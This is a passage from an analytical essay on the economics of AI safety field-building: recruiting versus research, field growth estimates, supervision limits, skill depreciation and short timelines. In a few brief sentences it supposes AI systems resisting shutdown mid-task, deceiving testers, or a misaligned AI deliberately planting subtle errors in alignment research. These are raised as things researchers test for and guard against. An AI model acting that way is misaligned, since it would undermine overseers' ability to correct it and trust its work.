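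The rule assumes a known deadline. If transformative AI instead has the same chance of arriving every year, and each recruit would work for ten years, the example recruiter breaks even with a median of about 2.8 years. The recruits then have slightly less than an even chance of starting before AI arrives, but they make up for this with the work they do if it arrives late. With a two-year median, a year of recruiting produces 0.49 years of research on average, and a year of research produces 0.85. With a twelve-year median, the averages are 3.2 and 0.97. If both forecasts are equally plausible, recruiting produces about twice as much research on average.

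### What a second generation adds

Suppose recruits spend their first productive year recruiting instead of doing research. The half a person added by the original recruiter then adds a quarter of a person, who starts work after six years. The table shows how much research the original recruiter's year produces, with k = 0.5 and L = 3 for both generations.

| Years remaining | Recruiter does research | Recruits only do research | Recruits spend a year recruiting first |
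|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 8.5 | 11.5 |

If only five years remain, the second generation arrives too late to contribute, and the year the first generation spent recruiting it is wasted. It takes until year eight for the second generation to make up for that year. Even if the first generation could recruit without losing research time, the second would add only half a year of research by year eight, raising the total from 2.5 years to 3.

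At this rate, each generation is half the size of the one before. If everyone recruited for one year, all the later generations together would never add up to more than the first. Growth compounds strongly only if people recruit more than one person each over their careers, either because k is high or because they keep recruiting year after year. A professor who trains a new student every year for thirty years can do that, but if timelines are short, most of those students will arrive long after the deadline.

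### How fast the field is growing

The best count of people in the field is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, also gave a total of about 400 people.

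McAleese listed organisations, estimated the number of relevant staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and fitted a curve to the totals since 2010. The curve for technical staff grows by 21% a year. At that rate the field would be 1.5 times as large after two years and almost ten times as large after twelve.

Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts directly gives faster growth than the fitted curve. Technical staff doubled in three years, or 26% a year, and the combined total grew by about 40% a year. The fitted curve is probably too flat, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had its current number of safety staff. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 in every year since 2010. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then working on catastrophic risks from AI. The curve gives about 50, which McAleese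 agreed was too high. Growing from 30 people to 600 in ten years would take 35% a year. However, the direct comparison may exaggerate growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed.

The totals are uncertain too. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 McAleese listed, while someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on relevant topics. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising as new information came in, and inferred that the true 2025 figure might be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The list also leaves out most academics whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. These academics may be the fastest-growing group, since many conference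 papers on safety have no recorded tie to the field's own institutions.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. In February, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimated that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, a broader category than the earlier count covered. The closest thing to an update is Dewi Erwan's October estimate of two to three thousand full-time workers. Taken at face value, it would mean the field had roughly doubled in a year, but much of the difference could come from who was counted.

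In *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a growth rate close to McAleese's. Kidd says the number of researchers working in AI safety grows by 25% a year, while applications from would-be MATS mentors grow by 50%. Kidd would like the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which would take 33–78% a year. At 25%, it would grow sixfold in that time.

| Yearly growth | Based on | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 12 years |
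|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | McAleese's curve for technical staff | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 9.8 times |
| 25% | Kidd's figure for working researchers | 1.6 times | 3.1 times | 15 times |
| 40% | McAleese's totals for 2022 and 2025 | 2.0 times | 5.4 times | 57 times |

These rates have similar effects over two years but very different effects over twelve, so knowing which is right matters much more to someone with long timelines.

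AI companies have been growing faster than the safety field. Kidd says the leading ones have grown two- to threefold a year. That can't continue for long, since a company with 5,000 staff that doubled every year would employ about 20 million people after twelve years. A commenter on McAleese's count estimated that the number of people working to make AI more capable grows by 30–40% a year. If that number grew by 35% a year and technical safety staff by 21%, the ratio of safety staff to capabilities staff would fall by a fifth in two years and by almost three-quarters in twelve.

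The ratio may matter less than the number of people the problem needs. McAleese compares AI safety with other large technical projects, using rough figures from ChatGPT: about 2,000 researchers worked on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, about 3,000 on the Human Genome Project, and about 3,000 at the physics laboratory CERN. Growing at 21% a year from 600 people, the technical field would pass 3,000 in about eight and a half years. But these projects had much clearer goals than AI safety. A commenter also replied that having too few people would be far worse than having too many.

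### Whether recruiting explains the growth

A field can grow exponentially without its members recruiting anyone. Newcomers may read about AI in the news or take a safety job because an AI company offers one. Suppose a field of 100 people grows at the observed rate, gaining 21 people over the next year, and that its members recruited all of them. If recruits take three years to train, members recruited those 21 when the field had about 62 people. If each year of recruiting work brings in half a recruit (k = 0.5), this took 42 years of work, or about two-thirds of everyone's time that year.

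The field spends far less time than that on recruiting, so either each recruiter brings in far more than half a person a year, or most newcomers arrive for other reasons. If recruiters cause the growth, adding one today leads to a long chain of further recruiters, but if public interest causes it, the field would grow nearly as fast without recruiters.

MATS shows how hard k is to estimate. By its own figures, it produces roughly 150 people a year who stay in the field. McAleese counted 20 staff at MATS in 2025, which makes more than seven people per employee. An hour a week from each fellow's mentor adds only about one person-year of work in total. But k should include only people who would not have joined the field otherwise. If that is true of one in ten of those fellows, k is about 0.7, and if it is true of one in fifteen, k is 0.5. MATS has probably hired more staff since the count,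 which would lower both figures. The five-year break-even point is therefore plausible for a large fellowship, but it depends mainly on the share of fellows who would not have joined otherwise, which nobody has measured.

### Too few senior staff and jobs

The shortage of senior people to supervise newcomers already limits growth. According to MATS, organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more junior staff. Some larger organisations could have managed more staff but couldn't get approval to hire them.

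Growth limited in this way is linear for years before it can compound. Suppose a field of 600 people includes 100 research leads, each of whom can take on one new person a year, and that it takes eight years to become a lead. The field gains 100 people a year, so its growth rate falls from 17% in the first year to less than 8% in the eighth. After eight years it has 1,400 people, compared with about 2,750 if it had grown by 21% a year. The first recruits can then begin to supervise others.

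Willing mentors for a short fellowship are easier to find than full-time supervisors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Some of those it rejected may not have been good mentors, but the tightest limit seems to come after the fellowship, when an employer has to supervise someone full time. Fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, perhaps as many as the whole field employs. Only 6% of the 69 vacancies in *AIS Hiring Snapshot* were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. Those vacancies came from eight organisations and excluded the leading AI companies, so they cover a small part of the market.

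When jobs are scarce, a new recruit may simply take a place that somebody else would have filled. The break-even rule then needs another term. If a fraction p of a recruit's work is additional, recruiting is better than research when

T > L + 1/(p × k)

With k = 0.5 and L = 3, the break-even time rises from five years to seven if only half of a recruit's work is additional. It rises to 13 years if the recruit displaces someone almost as good, so that only a fifth of the recruit's work is additional. In that case, a funder with a 12-year horizon would do better to pay for research.

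Recruiting people who can supervise others avoids much of this problem. Suppose a recruiter has a one-in-five chance each year of persuading a professor to move half of their group's work to safety. By the earlier estimates, this adds 1.5 years of research annually after a one-year delay, so the recruiter breaks even after about four years and four months. The professor's students also already have a supervisor. Employers told MATS that four-week work trials could let them screen four to five times as many candidates, but faster screening doesn't help an organisation that has nobody to manage the people it picks.

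### People who leave or work on capabilities

Departures have little effect on the break-even time but a large effect on long-run growth. If a tenth of recruits leave each year, the recruiter in the example breaks even about three months later, but over twelve years that recruiter's year produces 2.9 years of research instead of 4.5. A larger field also needs more recruits to replace the people who leave. At the same departure rate, a field of 1,100 people needs 110 recruits a year to stay the same size, and a field of 11,000 needs 1,100. There is no good estimate of the real departure rate.

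Recruits who end up making AI more capable do more damage than those who leave the field. One person helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020, partly in the hope of multiplying their own impact. Their most obvious success was persuading a participant to work on AI safety, but a few months later that participant quit an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still guessed that the workshops did more good than harm overall, but warned that a few conversations can redirect someone's career and that recruiters know too little about the person to predict the direction.

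Suppose each recruit who ends up in capabilities work cancels the work of three safety researchers. If a tenth of recruits work on capabilities, the net benefit falls to 60% of what it would be if they all worked on safety, and the break-even time rises from five years to about six years and four months. If a quarter of them do, the net benefit is zero and recruiting never breaks even.

The figure of three is invented, and people in the field disagree about whom to count. One critic of Kidd's essay thinks safety researchers at the leading AI companies have contributed little to solving the problem and face pressure to understate the risks. Kidd thinks their work is valuable and would like more people to do it. This disagreement matters a lot for a fellowship that sends many of its graduates to those companies.

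### Whether newcomers are getting weaker

Ord warned in 2014 that rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He also expected growth to slow once the most interested people had joined. In the discussion of Kidd's essay, several people argued about whether this has begun at MATS.

The critic thought the typical MATS fellow had become worse with each recent cohort and that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed from experience, saying that mentors' ratings and coding scores had risen and the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategy, but thought this was an improvement.

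The acceptance rate can't settle the argument. More applicants give MATS more choice, but as the critic pointed out, fellowships that lead to prestigious jobs also attract people who are good at looking suitable. Rising ratings are better evidence, though MATS has changed its mentors, and the newer ones may value different skills. Comparing ratings from the same mentor across several cohorts would be a fairer test.

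A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had fallen slightly. They remembered more outstanding people in the earlier group, but also more very weak ones, and most of the later group still seemed seriously concerned about existential risk. Another commenter suggested that the first programmes could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that most of those people have now taken part. This is the slowdown Ord predicted, and it changes who applies before it reduces the number of applicants.

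Kidd argues that a larger field would achieve more even if its average researcher were weaker. If the field doubled in size and the average researcher became 20% less productive, total output would still rise by 60%. This assumes that the newcomers don't make the existing researchers less productive. Cotton-Barratt, who published a model of movement growth in 2015, warned in 2017 that the ideal community for some problems may include most of the people who are very well placed to contribute and few others, because a larger group makes it harder for them to coordinate. Kidd notes that AI companies grew quickly, apparently without worrying about dilution. But customers soon tell a company when its products get worse, whereas a safety nonprofit may not find out for years that its research was useless.

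### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that adding talented researchers brings a solution to alignment much closer. He thinks people who can lead promising alignment research each follow their own intuition in a new direction, so their work doesn't speed up one another's. He gives Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth as examples. Assistants and support staff might double one such person's speed, but a second research leader would start from the beginning. Soares had tried and failed several times to get such people to work in the same direction.

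Soares illustrates the worry with a deliberately crude model in which every visionary's approach would succeed after 30 years of study. The problem is then solved 30 years after the first visionary starts, however many others join. Soares accepts that real approaches take different amounts of time, so each new person shortens the expected wait a little.

Adding researchers who try separate approaches could at first greatly shorten the time to a solution. Suppose each approach would take between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher would take 30 years on average. With four researchers on separate approaches, the quickest would take 18 years on average, with nine it would take 14, and with nineteen it would take 12. The first three additions save twelve years, but going from nine researchers to nineteen saves only two. More people also help if most approaches fail.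 If each has a 10% chance of working, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Soares's argument is therefore stronger against expanding a field that already has many independent directions than against adding people to one that has only a few.

Geoffrey Miller, replying to Soares, estimated that fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, which broadly supports the same conclusion. Another reader asked whether anybody had estimated what share of research hours must be done in sequence, and nobody offered a figure. The share matters because quadrupling the number of researchers cuts the total time by 60% if a fifth of the work is sequential and the rest can be divided perfectly, but by less than 40% if half is sequential. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any of the other four considerations, because examples in business research suggested that work needs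 to start only a couple of years early.

Much AI safety work can be done in parallel and doesn't depend on visionaries. Twenty people can test twenty models for dangerous abilities at once, and inspectors in different countries don't have to wait for each other. The break-even rule applies to this work with few changes. For research that needs a new theory, a recruiter should put less weight on how many people join and more on how soon someone starts on a direction that nobody else is pursuing. A recruit who starts a 15-year line of research two years from now would finish five years after a twelve-year median timeline, unless AI speeds up the work.

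## How research skills lose value when AI methods change

The growth calculations assumed that people stay as useful as they were on the day they finished training. In practice, some of what they learned goes out of date. Depreciation is the yearly loss in usefulness of knowledge or skill, here mainly because AI methods change. If a skill loses a fraction d of its value each year, the share left after t years is

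(1 − d)^t

A skill that loses 15% of its value each year keeps 72% after two years, 38% after six and 14% after twelve, unless its owner updates it. Its expected value also depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive first. After t years, the expected share of the original value is S(t) × (1 − d)^t, where S(t) is the probability that transformative AI has not yet arrived and d is the annual loss. With a twelve-year median for transformative AI, that share is 27% after six years.

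Long courses lose more of their value than short ones, because students learn some of the material years before they can use it. Suppose a six-year doctorate teaches the same amount each year. If everything it teaches loses 10% of its value a year, 74% of the total is left at graduation. At 30% a year, 41% is left. For a doctorate to end up worth more than a six-month fellowship, it has to be worth more before either discount. The table shows how many times as much it has to be worth.

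| Yearly loss | Two-year median | Twelve-year median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 15 | 3.1 |

The bottom row overstates the loss for most doctorates, since students update their methods as they go and much of what they learn is general. It would fit a doctorate spent mastering one piece of software.

Depreciation also slows the growth of a field's usable skill. Suppose the field grows by 21% a year, recruits arrive with up-to-date skills, and nobody learns anything afterwards. If skills lose 15% of their value a year, the field has 9.8 times as many people after twelve years but only 5.8 times as much usable skill. If the field grew by only 5% a year, the average member would eventually have a quarter of a new recruit's usable skill. Fast growth keeps a field's skills up to date, but it also leaves the field with few experienced people.

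### Four kinds of asset

A recruit who has just finished a fellowship might know how one company's latest model responds to certain attacks, how to run a fair experiment, and how to tell a promising idea from a dull one. These kinds of knowledge go out of date at different speeds. The yearly losses in the table are judgements informed by the evidence below.

| Asset | Yearly loss | Left after 2 years | After 6 years | After 12 years |
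|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of particular models and tools | 40% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Experimental technique | 15% | 72% | 38% | 14% |
| Research judgment and mathematics | 3% | 94% | 83% | 69% |
| Institutions and reputations | 5% | 90% | 74% | 54% |

Institutions last because they can hire people who know the new methods. A university centre founded to study one kind of AI system can study another if its leaders are willing to change direction. Reputations also last, although fewer people may listen to a researcher known for an abandoned method.

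Research skills usually lose value in jumps rather than at a constant yearly rate. A technique might keep nearly all its value for five years and then lose most of it within months of a breakthrough. If a technique has a 15% chance each year of becoming worthless, its average value falls exactly as in the table, but for each person who learned it, the skill keeps either its full value or none. A funder can spread that risk by supporting people who use different methods, but a trainee who knows only one method has no way to spread it.

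The table can also help authors decide what to put in a textbook. On the earlier schedule, the first chapters are three and a half years old when lecturers adopt the book. By then, a chapter about particular tools would keep 17% of its value, one about experimental technique 57%, and one about mathematics 90%. Authors can cover the tools on a website instead and revise it every few months.

### Evidence from citations and model use

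Knowledge of particular models loses value fastest. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked scientists' use of 62 large language models in research. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after four years, while use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. The fitted curves imply that use then took almost three years to fall by half for the 2019 models and about one year for the 2023 models.

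Halving in a year is a 50% yearly loss. Trišović concludes that specialising in any single model loses value over time. The table uses 40% because a scientist who drops one model usually picks up a similar one and keeps much of the know-how. The study also excluded models whose use was still rising, which makes lifespans look shorter than they are.

Trending topics change even faster. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,388 papers that users of the AI platform Hugging Face had picked out since May 2023. The median topic took eight months to reach its largest share of these papers and one month to lose half of that share. These figures are a poor measure of how fast knowledge becomes useless, because researchers can keep using a method long after people stop sharing papers about it. Some topics also had only 15 papers in total, so a peak could be one unusually busy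 month.

Citations change more slowly. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Citations to a paper peaked about a year after publication and then halved roughly every four years, a loss of 16% a year. Highly cited papers lasted longer. This rate of decline is the main basis for the 15% given to experimental technique, though a paper can stop attracting citations because researchers now take its result for granted.

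AI researchers increasingly cite recent work, unlike mathematicians. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared about 300,000 papers from 2013 to 2022. The average age of work cited in machine learning papers fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years, while it rose from 13.0 to 14.2 years in papers on algorithms and from 14.9 to 17.2 years in one branch of mathematics. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) found a similar contrast within natural language processing, where papers cite engineering work that is about 4 years old on average but work in mathematics and linguistics that is about 13 years old.

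However, researchers in a fast-growing field would cite mostly recent papers even if old ones never lost value, because most of the field's papers are recent. If a field's output had always grown by 20% a year and researchers cited every past paper equally often, the average citation would be to a paper five years old. The number of natural language processing papers in Nguyen and Eger's sample grew about 32-fold in nine years. The citation data therefore support ranking mathematics above machine learning technique, but they probably exaggerate the gap.

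Researchers may also neglect old work that is still useful. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with older research on metrics for judging generated text. In 2025, 62% of the citations in reward-modelling papers were to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in papers on metrics. According to the paper, this is a sign that reward-modelling researchers are overlooking lessons from before language models became popular. Someone who knows the older literature could have an advantage in reward modelling.

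### From agent theory to language models

AI safety has already been through one large change of method. In the early 2010s, nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so some researchers studied idealised agents, imaginary decision-makers defined by mathematics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this work agent foundations and made it its focus in 2013, according to its 2024 strategy update. *What just happened?* quotes the question that Nate Soares said guided the institute's research in 2015: what would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler?" Answers to that question should stay useful when one kind of AI system replaces another.

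The institute moved its main focus to engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and later to policy and communications. In 2024 it closed the agent foundations team. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) described being out of a job for over a month and still having no grant. Demski had also lost much of the research time in the first half of that year to the decision process and then to looking for work. The institute had come to think that policy was more promising than technical work in general, so this was not simply a case of language models making theory obsolete. But it shows that an institution can suddenly stop supporting a skill that is losing value only slowly.

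Agent foundations has also almost disappeared as a share of published safety research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify papers from ten AI conferences, and found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the number of agent foundations papers rose slightly, from about six to about eight, while the total number of safety papers grew from about 34 to almost 1,300. The share fell because thousands of other people arrived and worked on other topics, not because theorists left these conferences in large numbers.

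The theorists' questions have remained more relevant than their mathematics. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 research agendas that could address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six that could address corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Both concerns predate large language models. An institute employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, said that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee is not a neutral judge, but the agendas offer some support for the claim.

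Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good behaviour, has a more mixed history. Lawrence Chan describes a small part of it in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*. In 2017 Chan was an undergraduate intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Many people there hoped to align AI through inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what people want from how they behave. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at the centre, had helped develop a version in which a person and a robot work together towards goals that belong to the person and that only the person knows. In Chan's variation, the person was still finding out what they liked.

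The first difficulty was working out how the robot should behave. It had to keep track of the person's beliefs about their own preferences, and the usual software became far too slow as those beliefs grew more complicated. Chan instead trained a neural network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The older software still helped check some of the answers. The project took 19 months, and the paper appeared in January 2019, one month before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

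Chan thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper. By 2022, AI developers were training language models on human preferences with a much cruder method, which didn't have a person acting alongside the system or consider whether people knew what they wanted. The earlier mathematics was too hard to apply to large models, and in Chan's view it wasn't very fruitful as theory either. But Chan learned to implement and debug PPO, run experiments and present results, and later used some of those skills at METR. Of the four assets, the paper's particular framework lost nearly all its value in three years, while the technique and judgment kept theirs.

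Experience with reinforcement learning then became more useful, because AI developers needed it to train language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 1,200 conference papers on the subject in 2025, 8.7 times as many as in 2017, and suggests that work on aligning language models and making them reason contributed to the rise. Much of the rise comes from growth in the conferences themselves, as the three main machine learning conferences accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Still, someone who learned the technique in 2017 for robots and games could use it on chatbots five years later.

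### Reasoning models and agents

The next change came within language models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement learning papers that Du and colleagues tracked mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first popular chatbots. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones.

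This change of method, which took less than a year, made fewer skills obsolete than the keywords suggest. GRPO is a modification of PPO, so someone with Chan's experience could learn it quickly. Expertise in collecting human preferences lost more value, though developers still need it for questions without a checkable answer.

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, had to adapt their tools to reasoning models. Many of them use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. *Paper of the Day* summarises how the company Goodfire trained two on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Researchers can often steer an ordinary language model by changing its internal activity from the first word of a response. With R1, steering worked only after the model had produced its usual opening, in which it restates the user's request,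 so what researchers knew about when to steer no longer applied.

Older ideas have also regained value. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in one part of a language model describe its computations about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. This made experience working with neurons useful again and skill in training autoencoders somewhat less of an advantage.

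Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has also returned to simpler methods. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that detect whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that his team gave up its ambition to fully reverse-engineer models and now chooses problems by whether they could help make current models safer. The same people changed their methods and goals without leaving the field, which suggests that their general skills were worth more than their specialised ones.

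Language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision could make parts of the old agent theory useful again. Researchers can now test whether such a system accepts being shut down in the middle of a task, a question early theorists could ask only about imaginary systems. A theorist would still need someone who can build the test, so knowledge of the theory is more useful on a team that has both skills.

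### What happens to technical workers' pay

Labour economists have better data on skill depreciation, but it covers ordinary jobs. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared the skills listed in millions of American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. In computing and mathematical jobs, 47% of the 2019 advertisements listed at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. In technical jobs, advertisements for workers with 12 or more years of experience were as likely to require these new skills as entry-level advertisements.

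Their model of a worker's pay is a race between learning and obsolescence:

pay in year t = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the career's basic wage, H is what the worker learned in education, a is what they learn each year on the job, and Δ is the share of tasks that are new each year. The last factor is the depreciation formula. Suppose someone learns a fifth as much each year on the job as they learned in their whole education. After five years, they are 55% more productive than when they started if 5% of tasks change each year, 18% more productive if 10% do, and 34% less productive if 20% do.

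American pay data fit the model's main prediction. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers but 33% more by age 50. Graduates whose subjects led to faster-changing jobs had a pay advantage that fell from 30% at age 24 to 20% at age 50. The decline was steeper, from 52% to 16%, when the economists left out education graduates, most of whom become teachers. An earlier draft, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, reported that the return to applied technical degrees fell by more than half in the first decade of work.

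These figures can't replace the yearly losses in the asset table. Pay reflects everything workers have learned since graduating, so it understates how fast their original skills went out of date. Many graduates also move into other occupations, and the most able technical graduates tend to move earlier. AI safety methods have probably changed faster than methods in the average software job did between 2007 and 2019. Training in current technology pays well at first and then loses some of its lead over broader training, and that pattern does carry over to AI safety.

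Skills can also become worthless without hurting the people who have them. Deming and Noray cite research on programmers who used Adobe Flash, a tool for animated web pages. After Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash, demand for the skill collapsed, but the programmers quickly learned something else, so their pay did not fall. A safety researcher who moves from one interpretability tool to another is in a similar position.

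Moving to a different discipline is harder. Established scientists face a pivot penalty, and *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that doctoral applicants who change discipline also do worse. They are less likely to be admitted and, if they enrol, less likely to graduate. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty. A fellowship mentor could provide that recommendation. By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) finds that scientists who changed direction more tended to gain more citations, though this may be partly because some moved into popular fields.

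### General and specific training

Longer timelines give an investment more time to pay off, but they also give methods more time to change, so general training becomes more valuable relative to specific training. Deming and Noray cite research that found a similar trade-off between countries. Those that emphasise vocational training had lower unemployment among young workers but higher unemployment later in life.

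Three hypothetical people illustrate when general training overtakes specific training. The first takes a six-month course on current models and tools, learning skills that lose 30% of their value a year. The second spends two years on mathematics and research methods, which lose 3% a year. The third takes the six-month course and repeats it every two years with new material. All three are equally productive when newly trained, and the table gives their output in years of work at that level.

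| Years until transformative AI | One specific course | General training | Specific course every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 8.6 | 7.0 |

General training overtakes the single course after just over four years. Without depreciation, general training would never catch up, because the shorter course lets people start work earlier. Repeating the course closes most of the gap. A funder who expects methods to keep changing could therefore pay for short retraining courses for people already in the field and longer general training for newcomers.

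Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive favors general training, because it might arrive late. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and a two-year median, the single course produces an average of 1.2 years of work over the next two decades and general training produces 1.3. With a twelve-year median, the single course averages 2.3 years and general training 8.0.

People often learn both kinds of skill from the same project, as Chan did. A fellowship can teach more of the general kind by having fellows choose part of their own project, even if the project is about this year's models.

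Specific skills are more valuable than general ones if transformative AI arrives soon and resembles current systems. Someone who can test today's agents for deception might be useful within months, and their knowledge would have little time to go out of date. It would also be more relevant than similar knowledge was in 2017, because the systems researchers study now would closely resemble the dangerous ones.

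But methods can change quickly even on a short timeline. METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate suggests that methods might also change twice as fast. A skill that used to lose 30% of its value a year would then lose 51%, and would keep 24% after two years instead of 49%. Even at that rate, if transformative AI arrived in three years, the person who took one specific course would produce 1.2 years of work and the person with general training 1.0. Specific training is therefore the better choice for someone confident that transformative AI will arrive within three years, unless they expect it to come from a method that makes today's techniques almost useless.

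## Reasons field-building can pay off on short timelines

Even people who expect transformative AI soon often support slow investments as a hedge, because they might be wrong about the date. The earlier in-time calculations already include this hedge. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2028 would need a different reason to fund a fellowship or a doctorate today, and people who work on AI safety have offered several.

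### Useful work during training

People learn research mostly by doing it, so a funder gets some results before the training ends. About three-quarters of the fellows MATS followed up with after its 2024 extension eventually published their work in some form. A doctoral student who is a quarter as productive as an established researcher would, in the first two years, contribute as much as that researcher does in six months.

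Trainees also take up the time of more productive people. Suppose again that a research lead produces three units of work a year, and spends four hours of a 40-hour week supervising a trainee. Supervision reduces the lead's output by 0.3 units a year. If the trainee produces half a unit, total output still rises. But if AI agents could have done half of the trainee's work anyway, the trainee adds only a quarter of a unit, and total output would be slightly higher without the trainee. With one hour of supervision a week, as in many fellowships, the lead's output falls by only 0.075 units, and the trainee is still worth having.

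AI agents may already be able to do the kind of work supervisors often give to beginners. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on the study's coding and optimisation tasks, which resemble that work. A trainee's contribution therefore depends increasingly on the parts of a project that need judgement.

This argument supports short research projects with light supervision, and doctorates in which students can start on an important question in the first year. It gives almost no support to introductory courses. For example, someone who builds a small language model at a bootcamp may learn a lot, but the model itself isn't useful to anyone else.

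### Handing unfinished research to AI

A research agenda that people can't finish in time could still be useful if AI systems can finish it, as Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). Once AI systems can do alignment research, somebody will have to decide what they work on. People can direct them towards an agenda only if someone has already described it clearly enough. Otherwise, people have to rely more on the AI's own judgement. Partial progress on agendas gives people more directions to choose from.

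Nesov thinks this argument applies especially to decision theory and agent foundations, which might take people decades to make practical. It matters less for interpretability and for methods of controlling AI systems, which could be useful soon anyway. The argument holds even if there is no chance of long timelines and AI takes over the research next year.

One commenter disagreed and guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful in practice, which would leave it with about 10% of its value. That is still far more than the 0.6% that an agenda needing fifteen years would keep with a two-year median for transformative AI, if unfinished work is worthless.

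A very capable AI might not need a head start from human research. If AI systems do research ten times as fast as people, two years of human progress saves them about ten weeks, and at a hundred times human speed, about a week. Ten weeks could still matter. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster and former grantmaker who now works at METR, thinks there may be only about 12 months between AI automating AI research and superintelligence that nobody can control (*Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, 80,000 Hours interview, 2026). Advice on which research direction to pursue could be worth more than the saved weeks, because a fast AI could spend all 12 months on the wrong problem.

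The worry that nobody could check the results is harder to answer. Researchers can test a method for detecting deception, but a theory of how a superhuman agent should reason may contain a subtle mistake that no current experiment would reveal. A misaligned AI could even insert such a mistake deliberately. One of Nesov's readers concluded that if AI help is coming soon, the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it will ultimately work.

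Somebody also has to run the research. Another reader predicted that AI companies would use their systems only for research agendas their leaders respect, so researchers should work on their credibility. A third replied that outsiders could buy access to models almost as good as the best. That would work as long as companies keep selling such access, but a company might keep its best models or most of its computing power for itself. If progress is accelerating, a model even 90 days behind the best could also be much weaker.

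The case is good for researchers who already have an agenda and can write it up within months, including the open problems, the approaches that failed and the results that would change their minds. It is weak for training new theorists, because a recruit who needs several years to understand an agenda won't be able to improve it before the handover. A badly chosen agenda could also lead AI systems in the wrong direction.

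### What AI can do in research now

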